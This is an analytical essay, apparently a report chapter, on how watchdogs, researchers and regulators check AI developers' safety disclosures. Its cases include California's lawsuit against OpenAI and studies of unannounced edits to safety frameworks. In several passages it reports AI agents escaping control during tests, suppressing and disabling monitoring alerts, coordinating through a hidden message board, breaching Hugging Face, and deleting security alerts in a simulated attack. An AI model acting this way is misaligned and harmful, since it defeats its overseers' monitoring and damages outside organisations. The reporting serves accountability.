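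According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. METR could not have found this gap, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether there was a broader pattern. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, so it did not need the company's consent.

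The numbers come from one side of a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. They may also count different things, since investigators might have received a list that included minor incidents or ones OpenAI had only just discovered. An outsider would need the list, with dates, to tell whether OpenAI had concealed serious incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri called OpenAI's response "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI is using METR's investigation as evidence of its openness. It deserves some credit for inviting METR, but it cannot use an investigation limited to a few weeks in summer to answer a complaint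 about dozens of other incidents.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure against the company. It had reported in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that admitting such failures is dangerous, although withholding incidents will also look dangerous if California proves that OpenAI did so.

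### A report on four companies before the attack

On 19 May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a different kind of counter-report, the Frontier Risk Report, which covered four AI companies. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it did not start from a developer's published text. The companies agreed to take part, answered questionnaires and negotiated with METR over redactions.

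Asking several companies about the same risks makes it easier to notice when one of them gives a vague answer. Such a report can also warn people before anything serious happens. METR documented dozens of incidents in which agents had misbehaved, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR also found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The warning did not prevent the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on the tests involved. It later estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

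With companies' consent, METR can see information they would never publish, but a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part next time. METR's worry in August about discouraging developers applies here too. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not need anyone's permission to publish what it had found on its own servers.

A company can also report only what it knows in a questionnaire. On 12 May, a week before METR published, OpenAI's agents left their first note asking other agents for help. OpenAI says its staff first saw the message board in late May, and the managers who handled the early July break-in still did not understand what the board meant. In the spring, OpenAI could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning the board.

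## A watchdog's complaint against OpenAI under California law

METR needed permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to see their records. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, worked only from published documents. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its main evidence was OpenAI's own safety framework, a voluntary promise that the law had just made binding.

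### What the law requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table is based on the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

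| What a large developer must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Everyone |
| Publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model | Everyone |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same office |
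| Report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

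Each company writes its own framework, which must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

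The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules can still be penalized. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for them, so The Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI but could not sue it under SB 53.

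### The disputed wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could, for example, automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with the risks of each danger level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. At the High level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", meaning protections against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, before "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column lists no exceptions, but according to the risk column, such a model might get past the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to contain it "in conjunction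 with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI had needed those safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI had already called its wording "ambiguous" in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

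A factory might require anyone using a certain solvent to wear a mask, and state beside the rule that the fumes can kill in a closed room. A worker who uses the solvent outdoors without a mask breaks the rule as written but does not run the risk it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's reading is reasonable in the same way, since it fits the purpose of the safeguards.

An appendix to the framework makes that reading harder to accept. It lists several ways to show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, nobody could meet it that way. The more natural reading is that every model at the High level needs a case for its safety, and that showing that the model lacks autonomy is one way to make that case.

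Another passage could support either side. In a table of possible responses to long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a model at the High level in any tracked category requires a report on misalignment safeguards. This requirement could apply to every such model, or only to those that are also autonomous.

Other readers mostly agreed with The Midas Project's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is modest support because a one-line summary can leave out a condition, but the commentary's author had no stake in the later dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The public text supports The Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, but a court might disagree.

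### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's defence also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, which outsiders could not check. The company told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability "based on proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for the ability.

OpenAI thus applied two standards of proof in one document. It treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule the danger out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because there was no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

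The test results were mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, it set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the simulations suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But the simulated networks had little of a real target's active defence, and the model solved none of the problems when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks.

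OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring looked at activity only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. This candid statement gave The Midas Project some of its best material. On the stricter reading, OpenAI had nearly admitted a violation.

### A new framework and a second complaint

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

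The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opened the November 2026 lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California may have chosen these laws partly because SB 53 provides for penalties but not for court orders to change a company's practices, and the state wants both. The state does allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, a charge similar to The Midas Project's.

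OpenAI's binding promise changed in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The description of tier 2, the middle danger level for cybersecurity, repeats much of the old wording for High but drops the specific demand for safeguards against misalignment. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. An outsider would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken this promise than the old one.

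OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of the company's approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether the company has clarified the disputed wording in that framework. Anthropic had made a similar division just before SB 53 took effect, keeping its detailed policy as a voluntary document and writing a thinner one for the law, according to Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

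OpenAI narrowed its promise, but The Midas Project probably did not cause the change. OpenAI had published its note about the ambiguity when it released the model, before the complaint became news. It also had other reasons to write a new framework, which addresses European rules as well as Californian ones. The complaint may have encouraged OpenAI's lawyers to prefer vaguer wording, though no public evidence shows this. It did not lead to a visible correction of the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

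A company can evade even a precise promise by disputing what it covers. Gallagher describes how xAI promised in August 2025 not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

The Midas Project complained about OpenAI again in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its new framework to assigning each model a risk tier, from one to three, for each of four dangers, but then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

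This complaint looks stronger, at least for one of the four dangers. SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, and anyone can see that the tiers are missing. OpenAI can answer that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, a rating that means nearly the same as tier 3. But the Preparedness Framework has no full equivalent of the fourth category, loss of control, although it covers models that speed up AI research. Loss of control was the risk readers had most reason to ask about after the events of July.

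### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, between the two complaints, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems, and to improve security throughout development.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Under the law's final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An earlier draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), also counted damage to money or property, which might have covered the attack.

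OpenAI's proposal moved towards what The Midas Project had wanted in February, since both concern the control of models before and outside public release. The July attack explains the change better than the complaint does. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another possible motive. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford them, but also that such protections might be necessary.

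Neither change would help an outsider check whether a company follows its framework. The Assembly committee had proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030 for that purpose, but the final law does not include them.

### Employees as sources

An employee could settle questions that The Midas Project could only argue about, such as what OpenAI originally meant by the disputed wording. SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids developers to silence or punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

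Large developers must also let these staff report problems anonymously within the company, and must send them monthly updates. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that their report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

SB 53 protects employees' reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdogs. The state can keep the reports out of public records, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. An employee's report could therefore lead to an investigation without helping readers judge a particular system card.

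The earlier draft would also have protected contractors and outside organisations that help a developer assess catastrophic risk. That might have let a reviewer such as METR take concerns to the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement. The final protections cover only employees.

### Subpoenas to critics

Critics outside the companies face a different kind of pressure. In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its plans to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI used the case to subpoena several non-profit organisations that had criticised it, including The Midas Project and Encode. Johnston, of The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his organisation had discussed the restructuring with. Calvin, of Encode, said that OpenAI wanted his private messages with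 California legislators and former OpenAI staff.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's explanation is plausible for Encode, because a party to a lawsuit can reasonably ask who is behind a brief against it. It is weaker for The Midas Project, and OpenAI would not need a list of journalists to find out who funds its critics.

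A subpoena is far milder than the reprisals against some witnesses to United Nations committees, but a small organisation may have to spend much of its budget on lawyers to answer one. Former employees may also avoid talking to a watchdog that might have to hand over their messages. The subpoena did not silence the Midas Project, which went on to file two complaints against OpenAI. It is much harder to find out whether the subpoena discouraged other groups, or employees who might have talked to them.

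## Scoring developers' disclosures from public documents

Like The Midas Project, other outsiders have used published documents to compare many developers at once. No developer can veto this work, but most of it, like Creamer and Simmons's scores for governments' reports on torture, comes closer to measuring candour than accuracy.

### Edits that developers did not announce

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. The Midas Project keeps a public log, the Watchtower, of changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. The log can show individual edits, but not how common such edits are. Zhu (2026) tried to measure that in *Silent Revision*.

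Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment was any statement in which a developer bound itself to a practice, however loosely. Zhu called a change material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strictly it bound them, what they would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Rewording that left the commitment equally strong did not count.

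Zhu then read each developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement, to judge whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes for which that reader would not learn both. The table illustrates the rate with 100 material changes, in the proportions that Zhu found.

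| The developer's account | Changes | Real example | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the change | 36 | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and its change log stated this | Not silent | Not silent |
| Announced it partly | 34 | Microsoft halved how often it would discuss improving its framework, but its log mentioned only "adjusting" the timing | Silent | Not silent |
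| Did not mention it | 30 | OpenAI weakened a promise to enable outside research and government access, and none of the twelve items in its log mentioned this | Silent | Silent |

The strict rate is (34 + 30) ÷ 100, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30 per cent. Only the strict rate counts the 34 changes that a careful reader could find by following the hint and comparing the two texts. The strict rate ranged from 48 per cent for one Google DeepMind revision to 86 per cent for Microsoft's.

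These rates come from 392 changes in eight pairs of versions. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. The headline figure therefore excludes the least forthcoming developer. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

xAI had declined to apply its limit on lying to its coding model. It later released another model that scored 49 per cent, just under the limit, according to Gallagher. In June 2026, in one of its unexplained edits, xAI replaced the limit with general language about acceptable risk.

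### Why a marked-up version helps

Some developers publish a redline, a copy of the new version with every insertion and deletion marked, which makes their silent revision rate zero by definition. A change log can leave out edits that its authors forgot or didn't think worth mentioning.

Zhu checked this on one small revision of Anthropic's framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Five of its 61 commitments had changed materially, and the redline marked all five. Judged by Anthropic's two written summaries alone, two of the five changes were silent on the strict reading. In the wider sample, longer explanations did not clearly help. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to have lower silent rates, but with eight pairs this is only weak evidence.

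Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not say publicly whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Anthropic published redlines for five of the eight revisions on Zhu's list, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. A redline of such a thorough rewrite might have marked nearly every sentence, and a list of the changed promises would have been more useful.

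Anyone with both versions of a document can mark the changes with ordinary software, so keeping the old text available matters more than marking up the new one. Zhu had to retrieve fourteen files from the Internet Archive. The thinner document that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 has a change log covering four versions, but the first three were no longer on the website when Zhu looked, so readers could not check the changes Anthropic listed.

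Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, so two people discussing a policy could be reading different texts. Zhu found nine such replacements, mostly harmless corrections of spelling or layout. In one, however, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework by deleting the words "match or", so that it no longer covered models that only equalled the abilities of existing ones.

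### Do the silent changes weaken promises?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. When a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70 per cent.

The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes. Developers were therefore adding to their frameworks as well as weakening them, but the additions don't cancel the losses, because a developer can add a dozen easy promises while dropping a hard one.

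Loosening a promise may make a developer's next risk report more accurate, even if it makes the developer's conduct worse. A company that must stop work if its model passes a threshold has a strong reason to report that the model has not passed it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

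Among changes with an account, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the shares were 33 and 30 per cent, which could easily be a chance difference. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But they more often mentioned the subject of a change without making its direction clear when the change weakened a promise than when it strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

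The 18-point gap is weaker evidence for this difference than it appears. Zhu tested it as if every change were independent, but the same people write all the entries in a change log and may be vague throughout. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but four pairs had no more than four strengthenings each. Zhu is right not to infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since staff may just enjoy describing what they have added.

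### How far to trust the silent revision rate

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with help from versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two other Claude models then checked the coding's reliability. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic made 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that Claude favoured Anthropic, but a human coder or another company's model would be a better check, and Zhu has published the data needed to do one.

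The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how cases are classified. It was 53 per cent until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from "not mentioned" to "partly announced". The strict rate is more reliable, since it fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. But the strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and it falls to 49 per cent if a whole section of a framework counts as announced whenever the developer announces one change in it.

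Nobody has calculated the same rate for other documents, such as banks' risk policies, so 64 per cent may be unusually high or ordinary. The study also doesn't show that California's SB 53 made developers more forthcoming. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect.

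### What companies disclosed when asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than Zhu's comparison, which covers one kind of document. It scores developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used. One aim of the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage developers to share more. The index's three editions give some idea of whether they did.

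| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | All 14 companies filed reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports, and researchers compiled the other six | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the 2023 questions but asked companies to answer them. On average, a company published new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 questions. The eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI only one.

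Some of the new answers were easy to give, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data. The average also left out the five companies that did not file a report, much as United Nations averages leave out governments that never report. But the gain among the same eight companies is good evidence that asking companies for information gets them to disclose more, at least when they don't mind sharing it.

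*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to file, down from 74 per cent. This time the researchers also scored six companies that had not filed. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that filed averaged 54. Companies that file can reveal things no search would find, but they may also be more open to begin with. They scored somewhat higher even on six questions about material that is public by nature, such as a model's terms of use.

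### Why the average fell

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of the drop occurred because the sample of companies changed. Four companies were new, and none scored above 32. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average. The seven of those that filed reports both times fell by about two, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

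The questions also changed, with 55 of the 100 in 2025 being new, 36 adapted from old ones and nine left the same. Many became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list those it had deliberately trained for. Others became easier, such as one that now required companies to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all. Nobody has scored the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining fall came from the changed questions.

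Some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, the model it was scored on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is therefore stronger evidence of reduced disclosure by several large developers than of an industry-wide collapse.

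### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13.

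Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to disclose it. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models.

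Wang and colleagues also used only the companies' own publications, ignoring press reports and leaks. This treats companies evenly, but it lets each one influence its own score. A company could get full marks by publishing a convincing web page about a promise it had broken, while one that kept its promise but published nothing about it would score zero.

### What published documents can and cannot show

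Documents are good evidence of undisclosed edits, because anyone can compare the two versions. They are slightly worse evidence of omissions, because a searcher may miss something. When the Index team searched for information about the six companies that had not filed reports, an AI agent repeated the search. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 questions per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for an average of eight. Earlier searches done without an agent probably missed things too, so some of the low scores in 2023 may reflect poor searching instead of poor disclosure.

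Documents can also reveal inconsistencies. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The public record gives good reason to ask Google about this, but only Google's own records could show when it tested each model.

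Someone reading public documents usually cannot tell whether a reported test result is true. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and instructions an outsider would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. An invented result would earn the same points as a carefully measured one, as with the scores for governments' reports.

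Outsiders can get around part of this problem by testing the models themselves. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests they refused. They could detect policy changes that the companies had not announced. This method works for behavior that users can see in a public model, but not for promises about a company's internal security or unreleased models.

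### Did any developer change its practice?

Developers disclosed more when the Index team asked. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. Some of these changes corrected the researchers' mistakes, but others added new information.

Protecting model weights is the most specific case. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index disclosed their security measures, and the 2025 Index attributes some of the disclosures to its own questions. Five of sixteen companies had earned any points for the White House commitment, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement, because only six companies were in both studies and four of those six had already published something. The new disclosures also don't show that companies improved their security.

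Companies can also learn to tailor their answers to the scorer. IBM, which scored 95, modelled almost every answer on the examples the researchers had supplied. This makes its answers easy to compare, and IBM did reveal information that no other company would, such as the sources of its licensed training data. But disclosure can be temporary. AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but gave no figures in 2025.

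The Midas Project's log has had less visible effect. In March 2025 it drew attention to Anthropic's removal of several White House commitments from its website, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias (People of Color in Tech, 2025). In July 2026 Anthropic updated a web page summarizing how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. The criticism may have encouraged Anthropic to maintain such a page, but the company might well have done so anyway. Anthropic's redlines cannot be a response to Zhu's study, because the company began publishing them in May 2025, more than a year before the study.

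Facial recognition provides better evidence that outside scores can change conduct. Bommasani and colleagues describe how researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in 2017 and found that accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later, all three companies had considerably reduced the differences. Amazon and Kairos, which the researchers had not tested before, had gaps about as large as those of the first three in 2017. Five companies make a small sample, and the researchers did not choose the first three at random. But they had a comparison group, which the Index lacks, and they tested the products directly, so a company could not raise its score just by publishing a better description.

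## What reporting rules for AI developers ask of outsiders

Researchers can score developers' public documents without permission, but they have no right to see anything more, and developers don't have to answer them. Three newer arrangements could give outsiders a firmer role: a reporting framework from the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, a European Union code of practice, and an accord between the White House and six companies. The European code and the White House accord provide for some outside assessment. California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits.

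### The Hiroshima framework

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has collected and published organisations' own accounts of how they follow the code. Each participant answers 39 questions, on subjects from how it identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content, and no outsider has to check the answers.

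The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025 and had published 24 by late November, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and not all came from companies that build AI models. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

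Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Participants seldom distinguished current practices from plans, and they described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without revealing how well it does X. Such an answer would get a point for good news but none for candour on Creamer and Simmons's scale for torture reports.

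Some of the largest developers answered mainly by linking to their own system cards and policies. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could because they prefer to manage what readers see through their own documents. A company that answers with a link can also edit the linked page later, which changes its answer without changing the report.

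Comparing the reports is also difficult. Thirteen participants described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, who objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Organisers may fear, with some reason, that stricter rules would drive companies away. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report, even though nobody checked the contents.

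Writing a report can still help a company by showing its staff where responsibilities are unclear or policies are missing. As with treaty reports, its conduct may then improve even though readers learn little.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that participants disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of a report, who did so, when, and what they found. That would help readers decide which answers to trust. But the company would still be the one describing the audit, so readers would need the auditor's own report to know whether the description was fair.

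### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

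The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. This matters because some of the most capable models do much of their work inside the company, where customers cannot observe them. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. A sentence such as "staff use the model for coding" might be accurate but omit whether the model works unsupervised for days.

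Under the July 2025 text, developers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, although it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to offer good terms, because a developer may be free to proceed alone if evaluators turn down a bad contract.

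The public sees much less of these reports than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Outside critics never read most of a report, so they cannot contradict it. The AI Office can, and the AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission used that power with little warning, it could serve the same function as the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

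### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the terms quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company must run internal controls on its models, give an internal team the power to check those controls and fix problems, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

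The outsider's job is to assess the company's conduct, specifically "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The clause doesn't mention system cards or risk reports, so an auditor could do everything it requires without checking anything the company has published. The assessment also depends on what the company intended its controls to do. If a company designs its monitors to watch only its public products, an auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended while agents in internal tests run unmonitored, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face.

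The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. The terms also leave open who counts as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the clause itself clearly leaves this gap.

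The administration's AI task force had told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the six companies. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published on 4 December, does not name an auditor or give terms of access, payment or publication.

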